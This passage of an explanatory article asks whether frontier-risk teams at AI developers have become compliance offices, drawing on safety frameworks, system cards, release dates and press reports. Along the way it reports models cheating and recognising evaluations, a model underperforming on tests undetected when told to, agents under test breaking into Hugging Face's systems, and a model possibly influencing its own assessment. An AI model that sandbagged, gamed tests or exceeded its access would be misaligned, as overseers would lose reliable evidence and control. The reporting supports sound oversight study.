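# Frontier-risk assessment teams at AI developers: compliance offices or research groups?

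## What do frontier-risk assessment teams do, and what is the dispute about?

Frontier-risk assessment teams at AI developers judge whether the company's most capable models could contribute to catastrophic harm. The best-documented teams are at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also do much of the work of running the developer's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

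The dispute is over whether these teams have become compliance offices or remain research groups. OpenAI wrote in that framework that it could now "develop and deploy better models more often than ever". Every major release brings launch work, which consists of the tests, reviews and documents that the particular model requires. Critics suspect that launch work has taken time from threat research, the open-ended work of finding new dangers or better ways to measure known ones. They would call the result compliance drift, a gradual shift in a team's effort from reducing or understanding risk to showing that it completed the required steps. Defenders reply that the teams have published new methods, prompted safeguards and delayed launches. No developer is known to publish how its team divides its time, so both sides rely heavily on inference.

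### How an assessment works

Staff begin with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could lead to serious harm, including the actor, the steps and the model's part in them. For biological weapons, OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model giving someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field the expertise they lack to make a known kind of agent for a terror attack. Working out the details takes specialists. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They first settled what kind of information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a risk. A single alarming answer usually matters little, because an attacker has to combine many accurate pieces of information.

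The next step is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would matter to the threat model. The cheapest kind is a set of questions and answers. A trial with people is more informative for this threat. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports small experiments in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with help from Claude and some with only the internet. The groups with the two most recent Claude models seemed to do better. But even the best plan written with a model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. The experiments tested planning on paper, so they provided little evidence about whether a novice could manage the laboratory work.

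Such results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation, and it matters because a determined attacker would do the same. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, Phuong (2024) said that a few weeks of elicitation had raised scores by about another 30 percent. A team without time for that work would have rated the model as less dangerous.

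Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, for instance because it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic judged that its models were below its own biological threshold but getting close. In response, it invested in safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate models that scan conversations for dangerous content and block it.

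Outsiders learn about this work mainly from the system card, which developers publish with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they judge overall risk by considering capabilities, threat models and safeguards together. Anthropic made these reports central to its policy in a February 2026 rewrite.

The weakest part of the process is the link between the threat model and the test. Phuong called that link "very rough" in 2024 and said that the existing evaluations were too easy to justify radical action if a model passed them. Teams do threat research when they improve these evaluations and launch work when they run them on the next model.

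### What the founders asked of the teams

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would handle capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would also develop and maintain the company's policy on catastrophic risk. Two months later, the first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) assigned the team both open-ended research and regular reporting. The team was to conduct research, run evaluations, monitor misuse, forecast how risks would grow and keep a scorecard of risk levels up to date. It was also to look for "unknown unknowns" and argue for adding any new category of danger to the framework. Every month it was to report to the company's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company panel.

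In a 2023 conference talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, said the work was "not just about doing the science and getting the measurement" but also about procedures that would make necessary things happen "repeatedly and reliably". He also admitted that the field did not yet have much science. Two years later, OpenAI still wanted one person to do both jobs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes an advertisement for a new head who would develop threat models, run evaluations, set thresholds and determine when a release needed further restrictions. Whether the team still exists as a unit is now disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026 and the company's denial.

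Anthropic spread the work across more teams. Its Frontier Red Team grew out of the 2023 biology project, and the company recruited researchers to "experiment with future capabilities" and build evaluations that it could repeat at scale. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes how the work was then divided. The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team worked on threat models, and both built evaluations alongside two other teams. A Responsible Scaling Team coordinated everything the policy required. It also worked with compliance staff and Alignment Stress Testing, an internal team of sceptics, on ways to check that the company kept to the policy. Anthropic therefore had an office to administer the policy, but the people who understood the threats still had to supply the tests. Under the rules of the time, the company tested any model with four times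 the computing power of the last one tested, and retested its most capable model every three months.

At Google DeepMind, the first public mandate leaned towards research. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says the Frontier Safety Team's remit was "to progress the science of frontier risk assessment" and to refine the framework as knowledge improved. By October of that year, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) included both developing and running the dangerous-capability evaluations. The emphasis has since moved towards governance. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the Frontier Safety work "drives internal governance for severe risks" and now involves a huge number of teams across Google. The change in wording between two blog posts is thin evidence of a drift towards compliance,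 and the later post also lists new research that fed into the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, including tests of whether a model can act stealthily or manipulate people.

### Two ideal types

All three developers asked for both kinds of work, so the dispute is about the proportion. It helps to describe each extreme in terms that an observer could in principle check.

| Sign | Compliance office | Research group |
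|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The safety framework, the law or the launch schedule | The staff, following what puzzles or alarms them |
| What counts as finished | Every required test has a result and every document has a sign-off | The team understands the danger well enough to act, or knows why it cannot |
| What a surprising result does | Staff record it, and the plan stands unless the result crosses a threshold | Staff drop or redesign planned work to pursue it |
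| Who reads the output | Executives, board members and regulators | Other researchers, who may try to refute it |
| What staff earn rewards for | Complete, punctual and defensible assessments | New threat models, better measurements and warnings that prove right |

Real teams mix research and compliance, sometimes within a single project. Anthropic ended its 2023 biology work with more experiments it wanted to run than it had at the beginning, as tends to happen in research. Yet one of the project's main aims was to produce automated, repeatable tests, which a compliance office needs. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists its own lapses from October 2024. In one case, its testers had replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with tasks that the company considered a stronger test of a model's ability to work on its own. A research group would call that an improvement,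 but Anthropic listed it as a possible breach because one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first.

Rewards are probably the most informative of the five signs and the hardest to see from outside. A team can publish a good paper every year but promote only the people who get system cards out on time.

### Three positions

Those who fear displacement can point out that a test for a listed danger has a launch date, a reader waiting for the results and a definite end, while a search for unlisted dangers has none of these. If the same specialists do both, they postpone the search when launches come closer together, and they can keep postponing it for years without anyone breaking a rule.

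OpenAI's 2025 framework shows this imbalance. The company measures its "Tracked Categories" (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) at each covered release. For its "Research Categories", it promises to develop the threat models further, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible, but the only timetable it sets is a periodic review. These categories include sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, and a model undermining safeguards. A danger can move to the tracked list only if someone has found a way to measure it. So if nobody has time to develop that measurement, the danger never becomes part of the required release tests, and the system card can be complete without covering it.

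Required tests also become less informative over time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, said that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are under evaluation. Last year's test may therefore measure less when run on this year's model, even if it is run faithfully, and only research will fix that. The developers have conceded parts of this case. Google DeepMind warned in an early post on model evaluation that some risks "could slip through the net". Anthropic wrote in 2024 of "a serious need for further threat modeling". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describing some of the old requirements as "distorting our safety efforts". These statements show that people inside the companies take seriously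 the possibility that launch work pushes out research, but they don't show that it did so at a given company in a given month.

The opposing position is that launches make the research possible. A launch gives the team a new model to study and then a large population of users, some of whom will do things no planner imagined. Madry argued that certain unknown unknowns appear only this way. Repeating tests also has scientific value. Google DeepMind ran the same tests on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and, two or three months later, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Phuong reported that most scores had risen by about 20 percent. Phuong concluded from this routine comparison that the team needed harder evaluations and clear thresholds for action, which gave the team its research agenda.

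Launches also give researchers authority, because developers listen to a researcher whose findings can delay a release and may not listen to one who writes a paper. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, which are hard to install because they affect so many parts of Google's systems. Anthropic made a commercial argument in 2025, saying that agreeing on evaluation plans and thresholds in advance helps it move "faster, not slower". Nearly all of this testimony comes from the developers, who have reason to view their launches favorably. It is also compatible with the critics' account, since a launch can give a team excellent questions but no time to answer them.

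The third position defends routine compliance for its own sake. If a company promises to test for biological risk and to hold back a dangerous model, somebody must be able to check that it kept the promise, which requires fixed tests, dates and records. Anthropic explained in 2024 that it specified in advance which test results would count as intolerable, because this helps "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards". Fixed tests, dates and records are also why outsiders know that one round of Anthropic's evaluations finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Without them, even insiders can be unsure what their company has promised. "I could never really tell what we had promised", a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a publication that covers the industry.

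On this view, some drift towards compliance may be acceptable if it means companies keep their promises. But a company can fully keep a promise that is itself inadequate. Anthropic acknowledged that thresholds fixed in advance may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary", and finding better ones takes threat research.

### What evidence would decide it

To show that launch work has displaced threat research, a critic needs to establish that launch work grew and that the same team did less threat research than it otherwise would have. Several years of time records, kept by project, would come closest to establishing both, but no such records are public.

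Only partial headcounts are public. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, one of the post's authors put the combined alignment and frontier safety staff at between 30 and 50 in 2024, depending on who was counted. The group had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 before the post appeared. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team now belongs to an internal institute of about 30 people that also includes two other research groups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. By these figures, the teams are small relative to their companies, but the counts do not separate the people who run launch tests from those who look for new threats.

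In late 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed 38 articles, including work on finding and preventing flaws in open-source software. Research has therefore continued, contrary to the crudest version of the critics' argument. But the number of articles doesn't show what work the team postponed, and much of what it published concerns defences and demonstrations of what models can do, with less on dangers that nobody had listed.

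Decisions that changed because of an assessment would be better evidence of value. Some of these decisions are public, but the team's role in them often isn't. TNW reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the Critical threshold, and that the company had not said who made the decision.

Dangers that the teams missed come to light only when something goes wrong or an outsider finds them. Even then, a team may have missed the danger because it had no time to look, because it used a bad test, or because no amount of free time would have revealed it. Telling these causes apart requires internal records of what staff proposed to study and why they did not study it, and developers have even less reason to publish those records than their timesheets.

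## How much work does a launch make, and how much time is there for it?

OpenAI has published the procedure its staff must follow before a release, and all three companies' launch dates and system cards are public. Testers and former employees have described how long some of the tests took. An outsider can use these sources to work out which tasks recur and how often, and to make a rougher guess at how much time staff had for them.

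### One release under OpenAI's framework

Staff first decide whether a release needs an assessment. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must assess a new or updated model if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no earlier Safeguards Report covers the risk. The requirement applies to every frontier model offered to outsiders, to an agent that only OpenAI staff will use if it is a big enough advance, and to an old model released on new terms, for instance with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open for download. A smaller model distilled from one that stayed below the thresholds ordinarily needs no further assessment. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal panel, decides.

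Teams can save work most easily when a launch reuses an existing model. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is GPT-5.5 running with extra computation for each answer. OpenAI (2026) generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computation could change the risk. About eight months earlier, the company had not rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5 in the equivalent setting. This shortcut is reasonable when the underlying model is the same, but extra computation can make a model more capable, so someone has to judge each time whether the original results still apply.

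The next step is elicitation, in which testers are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses (which may have to be prepared separately), and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also train the model further, since an attacker could do that too. The company treats even a careful result as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques. It doesn't say how much elicitation is enough, so this step can take up whatever time the schedule leaves.

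OpenAI then runs the model through its full suite of "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of stand-ins for a dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the real capability threshold. The biology tests follow a weapon through five stages, from idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Deep dives supply evidence that automated tests cannot. Experts may attack the model by hand, biologists may run a laboratory study, or an outside organisation may run its own evaluation.

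Staff compile the automated results, along with anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the assessment can end there, so a weak enough model may require only an automated test run and a report on it.

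A model that crosses a threshold creates far more work. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each to the safeguards against it, gives evidence that those safeguards work and estimates the risk that remains. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach", and now assesses each safeguard individually. This is more thorough and presumably slower, though OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested.

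GPT-6 Astra's launch has made the most work so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Critical models need safeguards even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, isolated them more strictly and monitored every internal use of the model with tools, with staff on call who could stop a job. It also added alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use and paused work that did not comply. Security and infrastructure engineers probably did much of this, but the assessors had to judge whether it was adequate.

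After receiving both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead, redacting what it thinks necessary.

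The work continues after publication. In the 26 days after Astra's release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI added six entries to the card's change log. Staff clarified how the alignment tests related to the model's training, corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and noted that they had updated some alignment evaluations. They also added appendices for two smaller models and for a set of always-on agents called dots.

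OpenAI sets no minimum number of days for any of these steps. The 2023 version of its framework tied tests to training by calling for them at every doubling of a model's effective computing power. The 2025 version ties them mainly to deployment, although OpenAI can also choose a version of a model to assess during development. The 2025 revision also removed some routine work. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" risk ratings, which it said had played no part in operations, and gave safety drills a lower priority. Staff therefore have fewer fixed tasks than the framework's length might suggest, and a tight schedule can reduce the time for the variable ones, elicitation and deep dives.

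### How often the launches come

The number of launches depends heavily on what counts as one. A conservative rule is to count a launch on the day a developer first offers the public a general-purpose model with a new version number and presents it as one of its leading models. This excludes small and cheap versions, models for coding, images or speech, agents built on existing models, and updates that keep the old version number.

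| Developer | Releases in 2025 | Days between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 48, 113, 97, 29 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 87, 75, 55, 56 | 68 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 3 Pro (18 November) | 48, 238 | 143 |

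OpenAI's earlier releases were further apart. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo 237 days later and GPT-4o 189 days after that. The 2025 pace seems to have continued into 2026. OpenAI had published its GPT-5.5 card by 24 April and released GPT-6 Astra 132 days later, with GPT-5.6 in between, an average gap of about 66 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

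A team that needs several months for a thorough assessment can keep up with this pace of releases only if its assessments overlap. They often can, because staff may test an early version of one model while another is about to launch. But the team then has no slower period between launches.

The conservative rule leaves out many releases. By that rule Google released nothing between March and November 2025, yet it put out updated previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June before making the model generally available. At OpenAI, smaller models in the Astra family came out 19 days after Astra, and dots came out a week after those. Of the eight most recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in late November 2026, four were cards for a cybersecurity model, an image generator, a voice model and a classifier that detects child abuse images. The other four were addenda or updates to cards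 for existing models.

Counting documents would therefore give a much higher figure than counting flagship models. But it would overstate a frontier-risk team's work, since an image generator probably needs little testing for biological or cyber risk. The team's load must lie somewhere between the two counts, and where depends on scope decisions that OpenAI mostly does not publish.

### How long the system cards have become

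OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was 60 pages long with its appendices. It covered twelve areas of risk, largely through examples that more than 50 outside experts had helped to find. The Astra card, including the appendices that OpenAI added after launch, runs to about 248,000 characters, or some 80 to 100 printed pages. Anthropic's cards have grown much faster. Its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was a little over 40 pages long, the Claude 4 card three months later was 120, and the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026 was more than 200. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only six pages long.

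The number of evaluations is harder to compare, because GPT-4's card mixed scores with anecdotes. The Astra card's sections on everyday safety and robustness contain at least eleven separately reported sets of tests, counting each set once however many categories it has. They include tests for over-cautious refusals, protections for teenagers, harmful requests that involve images, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model.

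None of those eleven is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Many teams contribute to a long system card, and the frontier-risk assessors may have written only a fraction of it. The scale of a test is also a poor measure of the labour behind it. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for one alignment result, but a few engineers may have set that up in a few days.

Longer cards are therefore good evidence that developers test and report more than they used to, but poor evidence of how the people who study biological or cyber threats spend their time.

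### What the law adds

Until 2026, a developer that published a late or thin system card broke, at most, its own promise. Three sets of rules now specify documents and deadlines for the work. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

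| Rules | Due at release | Due regularly | Due after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A public transparency report, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | A yearly review of the safety framework; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, to the state's emergency office | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
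| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework must already be in place | Upkeep of that framework | A report within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office, which a developer can complete up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version | A yearly assessment of the framework; an update on the most capable model at least every six months | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

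Much of this overlaps with what the companies already did. California lets a developer put its transparency report inside a system card, and the EU's Model Report draws on the same tests and threat models. A company that already produces a hundred pages at each launch may have little extra to write.

Some of the additions are clerical and take minutes. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI tells readers how to contact customer support and where to find a list of the languages ChatGPT supports, probably because SB 53 requires developers to publish both. The deadlines matter more to a research team, because a six-month update or a 72-hour incident report falls due regardless of what the researchers had planned. A company can now also be fined for missing a deadline, but not for postponing a study of an unlisted danger.

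### Reports of shortened testing

The earliest detailed account is the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test* (2024), which concerns GPT-4o. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that leaders had pressed the safety team to hurry its new tests for catastrophic risk to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process", one of the three said. A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the team did the tests in a single week. This person thought the week was enough to complete them but called it a poor way to work, and said the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

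The Financial Times went further in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), citing eight people familiar with the company's testing who said that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, which is the best argument in either article that the lost time mattered. METR, an independent evaluator, made a milder complaint under its own name when o3 came out, writing that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds.

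OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later it published the revised framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) argued that better reasoning methods let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep pace. OpenAI would use a "growing suite of automated evaluations" to keep up, while experts continued their deep dives to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

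A test that used to take a specialist two weeks may run overnight after it is automated, and its scores are comparable from one model to the next. If the automation works, it should also free some of the specialists' time.

But automated tests need upkeep. OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests before Astra because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, and it had earlier replaced a set of standard safety tests for much the same reason. The current sets will also become too easy. A worse problem is that Astra could underperform on evaluations without getting caught when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that this happened under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Even so, a low automated score from a model with that ability is weaker evidence than a low score was in 2025, so deep dives have to provide the missing evidence.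 OpenAI promises them periodically and when its panel asks, with no fixed schedule.

Outside testers seem to have remained short of time. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Apollo Research could not conclude from Astra's good behaviour in its tests whether the model was aligned, because the model was so often aware of the testing and the testing window was so short. The account is second-hand, and a longer window would have addressed only the second of these problems.

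Anthropic most clearly admits to being rushed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff used the model itself "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested it and to analyse results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle have exploited this to influence its own assessment. The passage is unusual in connecting a shortage of time to a specific weakness in the evidence, but it doesn't include how many days the staff had or what else they were working on.

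Late documents are a second kind of evidence, easier to verify but less direct. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card 87 days later. It launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed its safety testing and Preparedness evaluations before the launch. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the six-page model card 22 days later. *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety and would provide documentation with general availability.

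OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so did not need one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 14 April 2025, one day before it promised in its framework announcement to keep publishing findings "with each frontier model release". The omission is consistent with that promise only because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier. SB 53 partly removes that discretion by defining a frontier model according to the computing power used to train it.

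If OpenAI and Google did finish their tests on time, as they say, the delay was in writing, reviewing or approving the document. That would fit a team with too much launch work, but it would fit equally well with a company that gave the documents low priority and few staff. The second case would be nearly the opposite of a compliance office, which would at least have produced the required documents.

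### A resignation from the team that wrote the reports

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, left the company after three and a half years and criticised the pace of its launches in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese article that quotes Apollo reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

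In the essay, Robinson described former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next ..." that Robinson thought necessary (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Robinson was criticising OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In one such failure, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

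Robinson's complaint is about a lack of care and redundancy, and hardly about paperwork itself. Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to 新智元's retelling of the essay, one of OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. More system cards would not have shortened that delay. Nuclear plants and airports are also among the most heavily documented workplaces in the world, so Robinson's remedy would probably mean more procedure, with more time to follow it.

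In the Chinese version of the essay, Robinson says that people at OpenAI were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. This is direct testimony, from someone in a position to see it, that launches crowded out other thinking. But it is one person's judgement of a whole company, with no dates, hours or cancelled projects to support it, and Robinson's own job was to get reports out at launch, when the pressure would have felt greatest.

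OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of Astra's successor after the model failed safety tests. The reply addresses Robinson's concern about safeguards but mostly not the one about pace, though shelving the launch partly addresses that.

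### What outsiders can infer about staff time

The public record shows that a frontier-risk team at OpenAI or Anthropic had deadlines for about five flagship launches in 2025, each with tests and documents to finish, and for a larger number of lesser releases. Anonymous testers say they had far less calendar time to test o3 than to test GPT-4, and OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become shorter.

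Calendar time is a bad guide to working hours, however. A week of testing may mean four people working normal hours or forty working through the night. Shorter testing might even mean that each launch takes less of the team's effort, leaving more for research. Critics tend to argue both that launches take up the team's time and that the company rushes its tests, and these complaints are harder to reconcile than critics usually admit. Both can be true if the number of launches has grown faster than the work on each has shrunk, or if the days saved on testing went to safeguards, legal documents and questions from executives. No public figures show whether either happened.

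It is equally hard to tell from the system cards how much time each person spent on them. Robinson led transparency work, and 新智元 reports that less than a month before resigning Robinson was advertising for a "safety transparency editor". So OpenAI had people whose job was to produce the reports. A biologist on the Preparedness team may have contributed a few pages and a round of corrections, or may have spent a month answering the editor's questions.

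The number of people who share the launch work is also unknown, because public headcounts are too coarse. Without it, launches per year are a poor measure of each person's workload. Google DeepMind's group, for instance, grew in 2023 and 2024, and the added staff could have absorbed a considerable rise in launch work.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty without releasing personnel records. If each system card said when testers first received a near-final model, how many deep dives were completed before release and how many staff worked on them, outsiders could compare one launch with the next. The closest public equivalents are METR's remark about o3 and Apollo's about Astra, both of which came from outside the companies.

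## Why would launch work displace research?

More launches don't have to mean less research. A company can hire people, reduce the resources its tests need, or let some staff work independently of the launch calendar. Anyone who thinks launch work displaces threat research therefore has to explain why these remedies fail or why companies don't use them. Economists and management researchers have developed several explanations, mostly with engineers, factory supervisors and teachers in mind. Their models show how and under what conditions displacement could happen, but they are not evidence that it has happened at any AI developer.

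### Running out of people

The simplest explanation is that launches use up the team's time. A hypothetical team of 20 people who each work 46 weeks a year has 920 person-weeks. If each launch takes 60 person-weeks and always comes before research, six launches use 39 percent of that time, twelve use 78 percent, and fifteen use 98 percent, which leaves each person one week a year for research.

With twelve launches a year, the team still has 200 person-weeks to spare, equivalent to more than four full-time researchers. But that is an average, and launches can overlap. If the 60 person-weeks for each launch consist of ten people working for six weeks, two simultaneous launches occupy the whole team, and three require ten more people than it has. If launch dates were random, six launches a year would occupy the whole team in nearly a fifth of all weeks. Twelve would do so in nearly half, and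 in about one week in five they would require more people than the team has. In practice, a company can space out its releases, although competition may push them closer together.

Variation in the work makes the delays worse. Krupka, in *Time as a Primary System Metric*, explains this with a single factory machine. If jobs arrived evenly and all took the same time, no queue would form until the machine reached full capacity, but irregular jobs cause long delays well before then. In the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and job lengths are both random, the average time to finish a job is its working time divided by the unused share of capacity. If the invented team worked as one unit, a one-week job would take an average of 1.6 weeks at 39 percent load, 4.6 weeks at 78 percent and 46 weeks at 98 percent. When launches can jump the queue, most of the delay falls on research.

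Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) describes a drug company that judged its animal-testing department by how efficiently it used its resources. The department therefore kept itself busy, and scientists waited three to four months for the results of tests that took little more than a week. The usual remedy is spare capacity. For decades, 3M scheduled its product developers at 85 percent of their capacity.

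The invented example assumes that staff numbers and the work per launch stay fixed. It also assumes, optimistically, that any of the 20 people can do any of the work. If only two of them can judge a virology result, those two may have no free time while the team as a whole is half idle. Companies can easily miss this because, as *From Project to Process Management* (Adler et al., 1995) points out, most planning tools treat projects as independent even when they compete for the same staff.

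If limited capacity were the main reason launch work displaced research at an AI developer, research would stop for each launch and resume afterward, and the scarcest specialists would lose the most research time. Much of the remaining research would probably consist of projects small enough to fit between launches.

### Rewarding the work that shows

Staff may neglect research even when they have time for it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that employers often pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured performance because rewards direct people's attention as well as making them work harder. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

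For an assessment team, finishing the system card on time is the equivalent of a test score. A small invented example shows how the incentive works, using the algebra from Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of employees who do personal business during working hours. Here, though, the competing activity is research, which the company also values.

A member of staff chooses an amount of launch effort, *a*, and an amount of research effort, *r*. Each unit of launch effort earns a reward *b*, which could be money, a better chance of promotion or a manager's gratitude. Research earns no reward from the company but gives the person satisfaction worth *m* ln(1 + *r*), which grows more slowly as *r* rises. Effort of either kind is tiring, at a total cost of (*a* + *r*)²/2. The person therefore tries to maximise

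*ba* + *m* ln(1 + *r*) − (*a* + *r*)²/2.

At the best mix, one more unit of either kind of effort is worth exactly what it costs. That gives *b* = *a* + *r* for launch work and *m*/(1 + *r*) = *a* + *r* for research. Combining the two gives *r* = *m*/*b* − 1, as long as the person does some of both. With *m* = 3, the results are:

| Reward for launch work, *b* | Research, *r* | Launch work, *a* | Total effort |
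|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
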